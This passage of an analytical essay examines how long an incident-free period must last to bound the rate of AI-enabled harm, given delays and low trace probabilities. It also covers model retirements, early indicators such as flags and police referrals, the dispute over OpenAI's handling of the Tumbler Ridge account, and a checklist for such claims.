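Suppose the goal is to be 95% confident that a system leads to fewer than one harm a month. If every harm were visible at once and always linked to AI, three months without a recorded harm would be enough. At one harm a month, three would be expected in that time, and the chance of recording none would be only about 5% (the rule of three). If the trace probability is 0.3, the wait rises to ten months, because only three in ten harms would ever be recorded. If those harms also take eight months on average to come to light, the wait is about 17 months.

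The wait ends when r × q × T × G(T) reaches 3, where r is the monthly rate to rule out. With exponential delays, there is a shortcut:

waiting time ≈ average delay + 3 / (q × r)

The shortcut gives 18 months in the example, which is slightly longer than necessary, but it never gives a wait that is too short. The table below uses the exact formula and an average delay of eight months.

| Rate to rule out | Wait if q is 0.9 | Wait if q is 0.3 |
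|---|---|---|
| Five harms a month | 3.5 months | 6.4 months |
| One a month | 8.6 months | 17 months |
| One a quarter | 17 months | 38 months |
| One a year | 4 years | 10 years 8 months |

The delay matters most for frequent harms. In the bottom right cell, it accounts for only eight months of a wait of more than ten years. The rest is due to the rarity of the harm and the missing traces, so better information about delays would hardly shorten the wait. Nobody will wait a decade before deciding whether to release a system more widely, so a period without incidents can't be the main evidence about rare and severe harms.

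For fraud, one campaign a month is too low a rate to try to rule out. With a trace probability of 0.01, that would take about 26 years, whereas eight months without a traced campaign would rule out 100 a month. For weapons projects that need at least 12 months and then another eight on average to surface, the 12-month minimum adds a year to the wait. With a trace probability of 0.3, it would take 29 months to rule out one project a month and almost 12 years to rule out one a year.

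Somebody may well record a harm during such a long wait. That would end the period without incidents, but the earlier months would still count as evidence. With one recorded harm, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 4.7, and the wait grows from 17 months to about 23.

### When the model retires first

Some models stay in service for less than 17 months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and scheduled the removal of its main versions from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, 190 days later (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the same day after 21 months, apart from a short break that ended when users asked for it back.

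An evaluator can keep looking for harms after a model retires, but this helps only up to a point. Suppose people used a model steadily for six months, with a trace probability of 0.3 and an average delay of eight months. On the day it retires, a record with no incidents is compatible with up to 34 harms, or 5.6 a month. After another year without incidents, the limit falls to 12 harms, or two a month. More waiting can't lower it below ten, or 1.7 a month, because seven in ten harms would never be linked to AI, so six months of use is too little to rule out one harm a month.

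A model's retirement date is also less definite than it looks. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promises continued access through the API, which other companies use to build models into their products. When OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 in June, it let users continue their existing conversations using GPT-5.5 instead. Someone could therefore start planning a fraud with one model and get the decisive answer from another in the same conversation.

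A model can also change while keeping its name. *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant and Retires GPT-4.5* gives 23 April 2026 as the release date of GPT-5.5 Instant and describes adjustments throughout May, followed by a larger update. OpenAI announced the larger update around 28 May, five weeks after the release, judging by the notice periods The Decoder gives for two models retired in the same announcement. The update changed the style of the answers and probably had little effect on misuse. A change to the safeguards would be a better reason to start a new window.

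Because models change so often, most claims about a new model depend partly on the record of its predecessors. Suppose an old model was in use for 12 months and its successor has been in use for six, with no recorded harm from either. The upper limit an evaluator can put on the new model's rate of harm depends on how much weight they give the old model's record.

| Weight given to the old model's record | Upper limit for the new model |
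|---|---|
| None | 5.6 harms a month |
| Half | 1.6 harms a month |
| Full | 0.9 harms a month |

The weight given to the old model's record makes a bigger difference than several more months of waiting would. Full weight is reasonable if the new model gives no more help with the harm in question, has safeguards at least as strong, and attracts similar users, and if investigators look for misuse in the same way. Evidence therefore carries over better from a stronger model to a weaker one than the other way round. A fairly high weight may be reasonable for scam letters, which older models already wrote well. For laboratory work, the weight should be close to zero if the new model can solve problems the old one couldn't, because people could not have misused an ability the old model lacked.

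### How delay gives time to respond

The gap between a query and a harm also gives a developer time to act. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crosses its threshold three months after the developer's safeguards fail.

At random times, the simulated novices start trying to cause a large-scale harm. The longer each one works, the better their chance of success, and an AI assistant without safeguards makes that chance grow faster. At a chosen moment the safeguards fail completely. Novices already partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. The simulation runs many times and counts the successful attempts.

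The risk climbs gradually over the months after the safeguards fail, because people still have to do the remaining work, and it eventually levels off. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so the developer has to notice the failure within two months.

The one month is arbitrary, and the three months come from example inputs, so neither figure should go into a real safety plan. The simulation also assumes that the failure does not change how many people attempt misuse. If news of the failure attracted more people, the risk would probably cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that need only a few requests, or only a few days, as an open problem. A voice-cloning scam, for example, could be over before the developer responds to the failure.

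The three months are useful only if the developer can learn of the failure without waiting for a harm. In the plan Clymer and colleagues describe, testers keep trying to get past the safeguards while the system is in use, and the developer acts on the results. A developer that waited for a recorded incident would learn much later. If the failure set one harm a month in motion, with a trace probability of 0.3 and an average delay of eight months, the chance that anyone had recorded one would reach 50% after about seven months.

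### Signs that come before the harm

An *early indicator* is an observable sign that comes before the harm, such as a flagged account or a foiled plot. The first victim's complaint can also be an early indicator for a fraud campaign as a whole, because it may come before most of the losses.

| Indicator | How soon it appears | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged account | Often on the day of the query | Very common before human review: fiction, fantasy, research and testing | Requests that look harmless, new accounts, models on a user's own computer |
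| Suspicious purchase | Between the first plans and the attack | Common, because most buyers have a lawful purpose | Attackers who already have what they need, most fraud, any sign of AI use |
| Foiled plot | Before the attack, sometimes only just | Fewer, though the accused may never have meant it | Plots that police do not discover |
| Early fraud complaint | Days or weeks after the first payment | The loss is usually real, but AI may have played no part | Victims who have not noticed, and the AI system used |

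In known cases, these signs have appeared anywhere from five days to more than two years beforehand. The Tumbler Ridge flag came about eight months before the attack. The first chemical purchases in the Palm Springs case came more than two years before the attack, but they didn't indicate chatbot use. The driver in the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion asked ChatGPT about explosives only five days beforehand, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprinted New York Times article. A flag would have been useful in Las Vegas only if a reviewer had read it and the police had acted on it within those five days.

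A fraud flag can come too late to prevent the first losses. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned because their owners were posing as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. Somebody has to match an account with complaints from victims to tell whether the ban came before anyone had paid or after hundreds had.

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when few users are dangerous. The Star reports that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of them are planning violence, and that a filter catches 800 of those but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. It would produce about 80,800 flags, of which only about 1% would be real. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the real ones, they would pass on 1,520 accounts. Just under half of those users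 would be planning violence, and the filter and reviewers together would have missed 280 of the 1,000.

Figures on false alarms are scarce. In Anthropic's search of its contractor chats, none of the 62 transcripts that staff read was clearly concerning. The sample is tiny and the users are unusual, but the result shows why a count of flags is a poor measure of danger.

If an indicator appears quickly enough, its absence is stronger evidence than an absence of harm. Suppose a provider refers to the police 30% of the people who use its system to plan violence, on average one month after the decisive query. Three months without a referral would then suggest that there were at most about 15 such plans, while three months without a recorded harm would suggest at most about 60.

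OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not disclose how many led to an arrest, how many concerned a specific victim, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If one in 20 referrals involved a real plan, that would be at least ten plans in three months, but the total would be much less alarming if the share were one in 200.

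OpenAI also claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and links to a report about a Brazilian farmer it had reported to the FBI. Police accused him of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the 54 days were continuous, police arrested him around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 from the following quarter.

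OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026, so outsiders may wait at least half a year for details of a referral made in July. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans.

### The dispute over telling the police

OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account made referral to the police a political issue. Before the attack, Gizmodo had described a company policy that let staff report a user to the police if a reviewer judged that the user posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI had also set up an internal channel after the Las Vegas explosion to show its investigators worrying activity. The monitoring system behind that channel flagged the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

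O'Leary's letter to Canadian ministers in February 2026 described a looser test, under which OpenAI can refer users who never mention a target, a method or a date. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to police if it found it today, and that it had changed the test "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about exactly when. An evaluator would need that date to interpret the number of referrals, because a looser test produces more of them even if users behave as before.

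Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that he had not seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman*. After meeting Altman in March, Solomon announced that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the RCMP and apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*, 2026). Rechecking those cases could show how many the old test had missed, if OpenAI published the result. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the looser test publicly. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

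British Columbia's government thinks OpenAI should have acted much earlier. It sued the company in California in September, asserting that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's answer to the privacy argument, which is that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy for Canada allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so.

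Nobody can know whether the call would have worked. The police would have had to find the teenager, take chats about a shopping mall seriously, and do something that still had an effect eight months later. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest that may make this somewhat clearer. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that a jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. The inquest covers the role of AI, how the attacker got her weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas.

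Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants a law that would make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for payments that may be linked to crime. He also thinks OpenAI has a reason to withhold chats, because they may show its product giving useful answers.

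Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, agrees that companies have an ethical duty to act on threats but opposes a legal one. He argues that if the government required these searches, companies could become its agents, and their investigations could turn into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, worries that the police would receive more reports than they could use. OpenAI is also concerned that an interrogation can be very distressing for someone who meant no harm.

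Experience with other material suggests that volume is a problem. US law requires companies to report child sexual exploitation, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a YouTube executive told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the police would be "inundated" if his company referred all the hate speech it removed. Both kinds of material are far more common than plans for an attack, so neither comparison is close. OpenAI now makes two or three referrals a day, spread over many countries, which is few enough for the police to handle.

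Privacy law is less settled than either side suggests. Legal experts told the Times that technology companies generally may not reveal users' conversations without a judge's permission, except in emergencies and cases of child exploitation. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on the subject, to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, but the judge found in December that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT (CityNews). Her ruling concerned court records rather than calls to the police, but it weakens the case of a company that cites the Act as a reason not to alert them.

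The looser test seems justified for accounts that a reviewer has already found serious enough to ban for violence, because there are far fewer of these than raw flags and the review is already done. The case for a general duty to report is weaker until somebody publishes the share of referrals that turn out to be real. OpenAI could learn much of this by asking the agencies that received its 200 referrals.

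Referrals can also hide misuse during a quiet window. If the police stop an attack because of a tip, no harm will be recorded, even though somebody used the system to plan it. An evaluator should count that case as a harm set in motion, or misuse will look rarer than it was. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risk policy at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of known cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. His point is fair and also applies to quiet windows, since a chatbot with a hundredth of the users could have no known cases and still be more dangerous per user.

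### Rewriting two claims

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a deliberate watch period. The company feared that people would use the model for spam and disinformation, so it released four versions from smallest to largest, which gave it a chance to stop before each larger one. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

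OpenAI reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse nine months after releasing the smallest version. The 774-million-parameter version had been out for only 11 weeks, and the full model had just appeared, so the claim relied on applying evidence from weaker models to a stronger one. Because people could download the models and run them on their own computers, OpenAI had no chat logs to search and could not withdraw a version once people had copied it. Its researchers watched public online forums, where they found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2.

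A fuller version of the claim needs a delay and a trace probability. Spam spreads quickly, so two months is a reasonable guess for the average delay. The trace probability must have been low, because a paragraph of text rarely shows which program wrote it. With 0.01, the claim could read:

Between February and November 2019, OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse of the smaller GPT-2 models and found no strong evidence of it. By November, the largest of these models had been available for 11 weeks. If a campaign is discovered after two months on average, and one in 100 is ever linked to GPT-2, users of that model could have started up to about 700 campaigns without any being linked to it. There is no monitoring period yet for the full model.

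The only operation involving Fable or Mythos in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was an attempt to copy the models' abilities. The report covers only a selection of cases and about three months of Fable's use, so people may have used Fable to prepare attacks or frauds that it doesn't include.

This claim needs a separate limit for each kind of harm. Anthropic can learn of an attack before the public does, so for violence the figures below are based on a shorter delay and a higher trace probability than an outsider would assume. They also assume steady use, so the limits are too low if use was growing.

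Between June and August 2026, Anthropic's investigators searched the company's records of Claude use for misuse. They published no case of anyone using Fable to prepare an offline harm. If the company learns of half of all violent attacks, after an average delay of five months, users could still have begun preparing as many as 24. For fraud campaigns, with an average delay of eight months and a 1% chance of being traced, the limit is about 1,800. For weapons projects that take at least six months, the lack of published cases from this period sets no limit.

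A company might reasonably object that nobody would publish this limit, because newspapers would report that Anthropic had admitted to 1,800 frauds. The number comes from assumptions about what investigators cannot see, and the true figure may be far lower. The company could reduce the risk of such reports by giving its best estimate next to the limit, with its reasons. Or it could leave out the number and still be more informative than "no known misuse" by writing that three months is too short to show much about fraud and shows nothing about slow weapons projects.

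### A checklist for a claim about a quiet window

1. Name the harm, and treat violence, fraud and weapons separately.
2. Give the dates of the window for this model, and the amount of use in each month if the provider will share it.
3. List where somebody looked: provider records, police cases, complaints or news reports.
4. State the expected delay, including the minimum. If the window is shorter than the minimum, stop here, because it provides no evidence.
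5. Give a range for the trace probability. If the resulting limits differ by a factor of more than 100, do not publish a limit.
6. Calculate the upper limit, and put a best estimate beside it.
7. If the claim relies on an older model, explain what has changed and how much weight the old record gets.
8. Report flags, bans, referrals and foiled plots for the same period, with the share that proved real.
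9. Set a date for the next check, and decide in advance which early indicator would bring it forward.
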